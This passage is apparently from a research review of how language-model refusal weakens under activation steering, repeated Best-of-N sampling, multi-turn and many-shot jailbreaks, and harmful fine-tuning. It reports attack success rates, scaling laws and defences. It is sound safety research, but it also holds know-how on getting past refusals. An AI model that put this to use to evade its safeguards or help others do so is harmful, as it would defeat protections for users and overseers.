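The timing also doesn't fit well, because the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, before the letter becomes likely, while the disabled heads are mostly in layers 24 to 31. The instruction must therefore do something earlier that these heads can't explain. The refusal signal clearly fails to form, but we don't know whether the model still recognises harm, because the team didn't measure a separate harm signal. The model's correct answers show that it kept its knowledge of the subject, but not that it recognised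 the question as dangerous.

### Written reasoning as a partial backup

In the cases so far, one failure was enough to stop refusal. Reasoning models may differ, because their chain of thought can preserve a decision to refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. It steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to the written reasoning.

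| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning helps protect refusal against steering, since the same steering worked on 70% of requests without that reasoning and only 39% with it. Refusal also partly withstands a change in the reasoning alone, since the model still refused about half of the requests when it received the rewritten reasoning without steering.

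These numbers are hard to explain if the stages depend on each other. If refusal needed support from both the activations and the reasoning, making both changes would unlock only the requests that at least one change unlocks alone, which is at most 87% (39% + 48%) if the two sets don't overlap. The actual figure was 94%, so some requests seem to have required both changes. This could happen if the activations and the reasoning back each other up, or if both contribute to a single total.

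The margin is only seven requests, and the judge matched human labels 86% of the time in a separate check of 50 responses. The success rate also depended on which layer the researchers steered, and they studied only one model. Even if the written reasoning is a backup, it isn't independent, because steering along a single direction from the start changed both the reasoning and the answer.

### Features that switch on when others fail

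Prakash and colleagues found dormant features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that seem to restore refusal when active features are removed. These are the clearest candidates for backups in ordinary chat models.

To identify the replacements, they removed the active features and recorded which dormant ones switched on. In Llama, 74% of these switched on at system prompt tokens, and about 97% of that group did so at the marker that begins the text. The model has no information about the request at that marker, because attention can't draw on later tokens. A feature that switches on there therefore can't be responding to harm in the request, although it could make the model more likely to refuse in general.

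The evidence is better in Gemma, where the features switched on at many different tokens and the first token accounted for only 16% of their activity. When the team forced the dormant features on during harmless prompts, Gemma's responses described meditation as potentially harmful at low strengths and refused to discuss it at high strengths. Llama's responses only repeated the word "no" in garbled sentences. Gemma's dormant features can evidently cause refusal, which they must be able to do to serve as a backup.

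The team searched Llama for features that interact with the first set and found a second group. Removing only this group led Llama to answer 330 of 372 harmful requests, so the original features didn't sustain refusal on their own. It also switched off 12% of the active original features on average and weakened the rest by 81%, which suggests that the original features depend on the second group. In Gemma, removing the second group alone led the model to answer only 8 requests.

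Random damage doesn't explain these effects, since removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features unlocked no requests in Llama and five in Gemma. But the team counted any harmless response as a failed attack, so when leaving the dormant features in place made an attack fail, the model may have produced nonsense instead of a refusal. The features may also be partly a product of the method. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

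## How compliance rises with repeated attempts and stronger pressure

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing a model's activations, which requires access to its parameters. A dose-response curve, which shows how compliance rises with pressure, requires only prompts and responses, so researchers can also measure one in closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o. The dose might be the number of attempts, the capability of the attacker or the number of turns in a conversation. Researchers can also vary the defence by giving the model more time to reason before it answers.

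A more capable attacker or a longer conversation may make each attempt more likely to succeed, while repeating an attack gives the attacker more attempts without changing each one's chance of success.

### Best-of-N sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests. The versions differed only in small random changes to the text, such as which letters were capitalized, and a request counted as answered if any version drew a harmful response. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of requests, 100 varied attempts on 41%, and 10,000 on 78%. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 0% on a single attempt to 50% after 10,000.

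The team found that a power law described the results well for many models:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests still unanswered. At an ASR of 90%, it is 0.105, and the unanswered share is 0.10. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 after 100 attempts to 0.25 after 10,000, so b is about 0.28 and each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved −log(ASR). Using only the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, the team predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the predictions were too low for the models that complied most often.

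This slow, steady decline has a simpler explanation than many layers of resistance in the model, one behind another.

### Why the average follows a power law

If each attempt on a request has an independent chance p of succeeding, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability decays exponentially as N grows, much faster than a power law. With p at 10%, the chance that every attempt fails is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found this exponential decay on each request, even in models whose average across requests followed a power law.

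The power law comes from differences between requests. In the simplest case, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate after N attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

So 10% of requests remain unanswered after 9 attempts, and 1% after 99. If every request instead had the average chance of success per attempt, p = 0.5, only 0.2% would remain after 9. The easy requests are answered early, leaving mostly hard ones, so progress slows even though no request has become harder.

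Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. A small b means that many requests are almost impossible to unlock. The result also explains why the ASR for Llama 3 8B, an exception in the original data, rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the available attempts, so it had no long tail of very hard requests.

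The exponent is therefore evidence about the spread of requests, but almost none about the number of barriers inside the model. A single barrier that lets through 1% of attempts and two independent barriers that each let through 10% both give p = 1%, so they produce identical curves. The curve also can't show whether refusal has a sharp threshold. Best-of-N changes the wording on every attempt, so if refusal were a strict switch and 1% of the wordings crossed its threshold, p would again be 1%.

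Much of the variation in how many attempts are needed seems to come from the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 between models. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defence called circuit breaking, so circuit breaking seems to protect a different set of requests.

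Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the explanation into a forecasting method. They assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which gives

ASR ≈ 1 − CN^(−α)

where α describes how many requests have a p near zero and C is a constant. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

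They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. This can happen if, for example, one attack always works on 40% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of working on each attempt at any request. The first attack's success rate stays at 40% however many attempts are made, while the second's rises from 20% after one attempt to 49% after three and 89% after ten.

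### Polynomial and exponential growth

Stronger attacks may change the shape of the curve relating compliance to the number of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared repeated sampling with and without an optimised string of text added to the prompt. Without the string, the share of requests still unanswered after k attempts fell as a power law, k^(−ν), which they call polynomial scaling. With it, the share could fall as k^(−ν)e^(−μk), which is eventually exponential. They saw this change in Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack.

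A sudden acceleration could look like an attack breaking through a barrier. In the explanation that Halder and colleagues give, however, the attack only has to give every request some minimum chance of success. Suppose p is spread evenly between 10% and 100% instead of between 0 and 100%. The average failure rate becomes

0.9^N / (N + 1)

which is the earlier result multiplied by an exponential term. After 50 attempts, 0.01% of requests remain unanswered instead of 2%.

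*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the exponential phase. The study tested 400 harmful requests and 10,000 random variations of each on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variations were mostly made by adding noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred.

Biroli argues that the exponential phase can come from using too few requests. Every test set has a hardest request, and once nearly all the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's exponential decay. The exponential phase began later in larger random subsets of the 400, as this argument predicts. The argument doesn't rule out Halder and colleagues' proposal, since a strong attack could also raise the minimum chance of success.

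Biroli's formula assumes that the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed. When fitted on up to 100 attempts, it predicted the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2 in the two models. But the methods differ in how they model the variation in difficulty between requests, and knowing which is right wouldn't determine how many barriers a model has.

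### More capable attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues used language models to attack other language models, testing more than 500 attacker-target pairs. They converted each model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test to log-odds, then defined the capability gap as the attacker's value minus the target's. As the gap increased, the log-odds of a successful attack rose roughly linearly, so the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve. Early Llama models did not fit this pattern.

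The median slope was 1.73. An attacker that scores 73% on the test has a gap of about 1 over a target that scores 50%. Its odds of success would be about 5.6 times those of an equally matched attacker, enough to raise an attack success rate of 50% to 85%.

The single-scale account predicts a straight line in log-odds, but sharp thresholds that vary between requests can produce the same line when averaged. A more capable attacker may also make better use of several attempts, which would mix the effects of capability and repetition.

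*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses the attacker's computing resources as the dose. Across four types of attack, it describes success with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A simple mixture of requests would have this shape. If an attack has the same chance p on a share A of requests and no chance on the rest, its ASR after N attempts is

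A(1 − (1 − p)^N)

which levels off at A.

### Longer conversations

An attacker can also approach a harmful request over several turns, starting with questions that seem harmless. *AutoAdv* (2025) tested an automated attacker that revises its prompts after each response, and reports success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% with five. The paper suggests that long conversations weaken a model's defences, but the comparison doesn't show this, because repeated attempts alone would also raise the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time. The true figure for separate attempts would be lower, because some requests are harder than others.

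Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, separated the strength of multi-turn attacks from the amount of searching they do. They ran five attacks with up to 50 interactions per request, then with at most 10 and no restarts. They also rescored the longer runs, counting a success only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 interactions | Up to 50, three judges agree |
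|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming can abandon a failing conversation and try another route, and their success fell the most when the limit was 10 interactions instead of 50. Much of their success therefore came from extra attempts. Crescendo, which steers a conversation gradually, did about as well under either limit. In some cases the method of judging mattered even more than the limit, since most of the successes originally credited to Foot-in-the-Door disappeared when all three judges had to agree.

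Other studies disagree about whether later turns help the attacker. *PsychJail* (2026) reports that its attacker usually succeeded on the first turn, with an average successful turn of 1.20 to 1.37 across four target models, but this attacker had been rewarded in training for succeeding early. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed only one attempt at each conversation and found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn attacks grew with the number of turns. This is closer to a test of pressure, but the benchmark grouped its conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so they weren't a neutral sample. A cleaner experiment would put the same final request after lead-ups of different lengths and measure the probability of refusal.

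### Reasoning time as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason and measured how often attacks still worked. Many of the tests had a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem accompanied by text meant to make the model get it wrong. On these tests, the success rate for an attack of a given strength usually fell towards zero as reasoning time increased.

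By contrast, an automated attacker that kept rewriting harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and left a question that the model's policy may allow it to answer.

Extra reasoning time did seem to help o1-preview resist human attackers. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning time until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The average number of attempts per success, from the lowest level to the highest, was 11.0, 16.8, 15.6, 15.9 and 22.6. If every attempt at a given level was equally likely to succeed, the chance of success fell from 9.1% to 4.4%, a drop of 0.77 in log-odds. With only 20 successes per level and little difference between the middle three levels, it's unclear whether resistance improved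 gradually or in a few jumps.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because a longer text has more places where harmful content can appear, much as repeated attempts give an attack more chances.

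According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning protects models most when they are already robust. A falling attack success rate could mean that written reasoning adds a separate barrier or that it strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

### Measuring one request many times

To tell a sharp threshold from a smooth response, researchers have to send the same prompt many times and count the outcomes. Few studies have done this in any detail.

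In Larsen's data, most requests received the same label on every attempt, but some varied widely. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers in 20 attempts. Those attempts covered four temperature settings, which may explain some of the variation.

Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one again 100 times, unchanged. At a temperature of 1, the prompts produced harmful answers at rates ranging from 15% in Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If refusal were a strict switch, nearly all of these prompts should have succeeded every time. At a temperature of 0, prompts tended either to succeed consistently or to fail consistently, as we would expect if that temperature made a graded tendency look all-or-nothing.

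Even with greedy decoding, small differences in hardware arithmetic can change refusal verdicts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of them changed between repeated runs.

In reasoning models, chance can affect both the chain of thought and the answer that follows. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled several chains of thought per request from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then ten answers to each chain. If answers agree within a chain but differ between chains, the chain of thought has effectively determined whether the model refuses. The outcome is still open when the answer begins if answers to the same chain differ.

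The most detailed measurements come from Biroli, who took 100 random variations of each request and sampled 300 responses to each variation. On the switch account, a variation should succeed either 0 or 300 times. Biroli instead fitted a smooth formula for the chance that a response is harmful:

p = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α is fixed for each request, η differs between variations and is never negative, and T is the temperature, so p for a request can be at most e^(−α). With the average fitted α, this ceiling is about 7% in Gemma-2-9B, 12% in Qwen2.5-7B, 16% in Qwen2.5-3B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the fit, even the most effective variation of a typical request usually fails in the first three models.

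Biroli also found a graded signal inside the model, which fits the single-scale account. In held-out data, a linear readout of the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, explained 69% of the differences in log success rate between variations of a request.

The formula can also be written as e^(−α) × e^(−η/T), which has the same form as two independent barriers, with only the second depending on temperature. At temperatures outside the fitted data, its error was between an eighth and a quarter of that of a version in which both factors depend on temperature. But the first factor isn't necessarily a safety barrier, because it could partly reflect how often a response that doesn't refuse contains enough harmful detail for the judge to flag it.

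The judge is the main weakness of these measurements. Human reviewers of Qwen2.5-3B's responses considered only 14% of those flagged by the main judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Biroli's forecasts for repeated attempts held up under the stricter judge, but the ceilings above come from the main one, so they reflect its errors as well as the model's refusals. The study also used random variations without setting their strength in advance. None of these studies tested the threshold directly, which would require increasing the pressure on one request in small, known steps and sampling many responses at each step.

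## Many-shot prompting and its scaling laws

In many-shot prompting, an attacker writes a fictitious conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. Researchers can add these examples one at a time, so they can increase the pressure on the model gradually and by known amounts. The method became practical in 2023, when developers lengthened the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) from the size of a long essay to that of several novels.

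In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 2.0 up to 205 examples and used a classifier to count harmful responses in four categories.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
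| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Averaged over many requests, refusal weakened gradually as examples were added. In the deception category, the log-odds of a harmful response rose by 1.28 between 16 and 32 examples, by 0.95 between 32 and 64, and by 0.59 between 64 and 128.

The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final request if they were varied enough. On deceptive requests, examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed. Varied examples therefore seem to make the model more willing to comply in general, while narrow ones seem to affect only their own subject.

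### The power law

Success rates reveal little while a model is refusing almost everything. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful response, which is −log p if the model gives that response probability p. The NLL is 4.6 at a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0 at 100%. As the number of examples n increased, the average NLL followed a power law:

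NLL = Cn^(−α) + K

C sets the starting height of the curve, α determines how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches. If K is zero, plotting log NLL against log n gives a straight line with slope −α. The intercept is the height of that line.

The law held for harmful requests, for insults, and for yes/no questions that test whether a model expresses traits such as psychopathy. The team tested the psychopathy questions on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With enough examples, all five gave the psychopathic answer almost every time.

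But the same law described how a model improved with examples on six ordinary tests of trivia, logic and common sense. The curve therefore seems to reflect in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, more than anything particular to refusal. Anil and colleagues show how such a law could arise in a simplified model, where one attention head averages information from all the examples and later layers use only this average. As n grows, the average settles, and the expected success of the attack approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. They didn't test whether real models work this way.

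We can't infer from the power law how many barriers a model has. On the layered account, the probability of compliance is a product with one factor for each barrier, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term for each. If every term shrinks with the same exponent, the total follows the same power law as a single barrier would.

The NLL of a written answer is also an indirect measure of refusal. It sums over every token of one particular answer, so it is often in the hundreds, and it can fall because the model has learned the style of the examples. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single word.

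### Intercept and slope

Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the curve's intercept, so the model became less likely to give a harmful response at the start of the curve. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the main text has it rising, which matches the drop in harmful responses.) Neither made the slope less steep, so each further example remained about as effective as before.

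To see why this matters, set K to zero and rearrange the law. The number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to a level L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Suppose an attacker needs an NLL of 0.5, which is a probability of about 61%.

| | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Training raises the intercept | 10 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Training flattens the slope | 5 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
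| Training removes the slope | 5 | 0 | No number is enough |

Raising the intercept only increases the number of examples the attacker needs. That may be enough protection if the examples no longer fit in the context window, but context windows have grown, and combining the examples with other attacks can lower the intercept again.

The team then trained models to resist the attack, using prompts that contained up to 10 harmful examples and ended with a harmless response. When they tested these models with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose again and the slope stayed much the same. Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave similar results. Model size did affect the slope. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer of them on many tasks.

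### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the examples as evidence about which task the model should be doing. Take just two tasks, answering harmful requests (task 1) and behaving normally (task 2). Before any examples, the model gives them prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂. A harmful example has probability P₁ under the first task and P₂ under the second. After n examples, the probability that the model continues the pattern is

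p = (ρ₁P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(kn) + ρ₂P₂^(kn))

where k measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The log-odds that the model is doing task 1 are simpler:

log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + kn log(P₁/P₂)

Training can therefore reduce harmful behaviour by lowering the prior, which changes the starting point, or by changing P₁ and P₂, which affects how much the model learns from each example.

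Suppose the prior for task 1 is 1%, k is 1, P₁ is 0.9 and P₂ is 0.3. Each example then triples the odds of task 1. The probability of task 1 is 45% after four examples and 71% after five. If training cuts the prior to 0.1%, the attacker needs only about two more examples to reach the same probability. If training instead makes P₁ equal to P₂, the examples carry no information and the attack fails no matter how many the attacker uses.

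To find out which of these changes training makes, Arora and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on sequences from five different random processes. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences from only one process, which suppressed the other four, and tested whether examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed behaviour back.

Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly lowered the prior for the suppressed processes and left what the models had learned about them intact, so examples in the prompt could still revive them. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples could no longer do this. DPO, a preference-training method, changed more of what the models had learned, including what they had learned about the process it was meant to favour. All the scaling laws fitted less well as DPO continued.

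The team also studied seven released chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The many-shot prompts in this comparison covered harmful requests from HarmBench as well as personality questions. Under the fitted law, Meta's training had lowered the model's prior probability that the task was harmful behaviour, but enough examples still raised that probability almost to 1.

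This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found for the intercept and slope. But the interpretation depends on the Bayesian law, which fits no better than the alternatives. On the chat models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three other laws, including the power law. It was clearly better only in the small models, where it predicted the rest of a curve more accurately from the first 5% of the points. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

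### Training that changed the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, flattened the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate response. Half of the attacks used the model's real markers for user and assistant turns, and the rest used made-up ones, which an attacker would need if a service removed the real markers from users' text.

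The tests used the longest attacks that would reliably fit, usually 48 examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed whether the model's responses were appropriate.

| Test set | Appropriate before fine-tuning | Appropriate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% |

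For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so adding examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope became slightly positive for the second and third sets of harmful requests. It remained negative, at −0.011, for the first set, where Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks would begin to succeed at around 256 examples, about four times what the model's context window can hold.

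Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the attacks with made-up markers, without which the training didn't generalise. The length of the training attacks may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested on attacks with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as those in their tests. Their model may have learned to resist attacks only up to that length, and they acknowledge that the slope could turn downwards again in longer prompts.

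The fine-tuned model was as good as the original at learning a number puzzle from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. So, at least in this small model, training can weaken the effect of harmful examples without damaging in-context learning in general.

### The position of a counterexample

If the effects of examples add up, one refusal among dozens of harmful answers should make little difference. Anil and colleagues found roughly this when they put 20 refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples. The attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

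Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, moved one refusal example to different places in a many-shot prompt for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Position of the refusal example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

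Text close to the answer evidently affects it much more than text near the beginning does. A law that depends only on the number of examples can't capture this.

Chen and colleagues also report that newer models resist the attack better. With 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, though both rates were still rising. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate peaked at 64 examples. The figures for the smaller models are uncertain because the paper gives two different rates for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples, 22.0% and 39.5%.

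### Adding examples and steering together

Bigelow and colleagues combine the number of examples with activation steering in one formula. They assume that the model weighs a target behaviour against its usual behaviour, and that both interventions shift the balance. If m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples, the log-odds of the target behaviour are

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

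The constant b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ scales the effect of the examples. The team fitted this final version of the equation, whose signs don't match those in one of the paper's intermediate equations.

The steering term comes from treating the behaviour as a direction in the residual stream. If the log-odds of the behaviour depend linearly on how far the activations extend along that direction, adding a fixed amount of it shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. The probability of the behaviour should then follow a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) as steering strength increases.

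The last term allows for diminishing returns. If every example were equally informative, the log-odds would rise in proportion to N, as in the law of Arora and colleagues. Bigelow and colleagues instead assume, based on the power law, that the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α). The total then grows as N^(1−α), or the square root of N when α is 0.5.

The model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

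N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is 5², or 25 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers N* to 3², or 9 examples.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 49 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

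The formula also shows how different kinds of safety training would change the crossover point. Changing b from −5 to −10 raises it from 25 examples to 100, and so does halving γ. Raising α to 0.75 moves it to 625. If γ is zero, the examples have no effect, so there is no crossover.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

The main tests used five sets of yes/no questions about personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and steered Llama-3.1-8B at 29 strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 prompts. They then fitted the four constants to the results from all but a few neighbouring steering strengths, and predicted the results for those left out.

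| Model | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked in Llama-3.1-70B, where the correlation was again 0.98 and the model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and 0.87 for personality traits that the model was already inclined to express.

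These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the test wasn't especially demanding. The team fitted the constants separately for each model and set of questions, so the formula predicts the effects of untested steering strengths, not how new models or behaviours will respond. A high correlation also shows only that the predictions rise and fall with the data, and they could still be consistently too high or too low.

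### Sudden changes without a switch

The results favour the single-scale account for these personas. Examples alone brought the probability close to 100%, and steering changed how many examples the model needed. If examples could weaken only one barrier and steering only another, examples alone could not raise the success rate above the share of requests that the second barrier let through. If that share were 10%, for instance, the rate would stay at or below 10% however many examples were added. Both interventions therefore seem to contribute to a shared total. Several barriers could still depend on that total, but they wouldn't be independent of each other.

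The behaviour can change abruptly near the crossover point even though the total changes smoothly. In the invented case, the same steering adds 4 percentage points to the behaviour's probability with no examples but 46 with 16. Someone who tested the model only with short prompts might conclude the steering was nearly harmless. The log-odds shift by 2 in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from converting them to a probability. A sudden rise in harmful responses is therefore not by itself evidence of a switch.

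A smooth average over prompts doesn't rule out a switch either, because each prompt can still change suddenly. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer directly, so their data could show whether individual prompts change suddenly or gradually near the crossover point for personas.

### From personas to refusal

Bigelow and colleagues didn't test whether examples and steering add together in the same way when a model decides whether to refuse. Their persona questions ask for one of two words, and models may resist answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy less strongly than they resist providing dangerous instructions.

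Other studies have measured how refusal responds to steering alone. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the most effective of six vectors made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 22%, 59%, 99% and 100% of 100 test prompts at strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. These rates follow the expected S shape but don't match the formula exactly. The log-odds should have risen by the same amount from strength 2 to 4 as from 4 to 6, but they rose by 1.6 and then by 4.2. The second figure is imprecise because it relies on a 99% rate from only 100 prompts, but the first rise was smaller than the second for all six vectors.

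The S shape also breaks down when steering is too strong. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters towards refusal. Refusal of unsafe requests rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, probably because the steering disrupted the models' processing in general. Bigelow and colleagues similarly found that extreme persona steering made answers no better than chance. In the models they studied closely, steering worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

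Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model's activations on harmful requests change gradually as examples are added. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same request and recorded the activations at the last token, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. Each increase in the number of examples moved them closer to the activations of harmless prompts, and with 16 examples they lay among these.

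The activations' steady movement fits a quantity that builds up with each example, as the single-scale account predicts. A switch at this point in the model should instead have made the activations jump from one group to the other. A later part of the model could still apply a sharp threshold to the accumulated quantity.

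## How fine-tuning removes refusal

Many-shot prompts and activation edits affect a model only while it runs. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and a small amount can remove refusal almost completely. This could happen because refusal depends on one weak control, or because training adjusts every part of a model at once and makes several controls fail together.

### From ten examples to near-total compliance

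In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 new harmful instructions and counted the responses that received the maximum harm score from a GPT-4 judge.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
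| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 6.1. The next 90 examples added only 0.3. Most of the increase therefore occurred between zero and ten examples, where the experiment took no measurements.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it after every second update. The attack success rate was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In log-odds, the increases were 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8. Refusal weakened quickly, but the average success rate rose over several updates rather than in a single jump.

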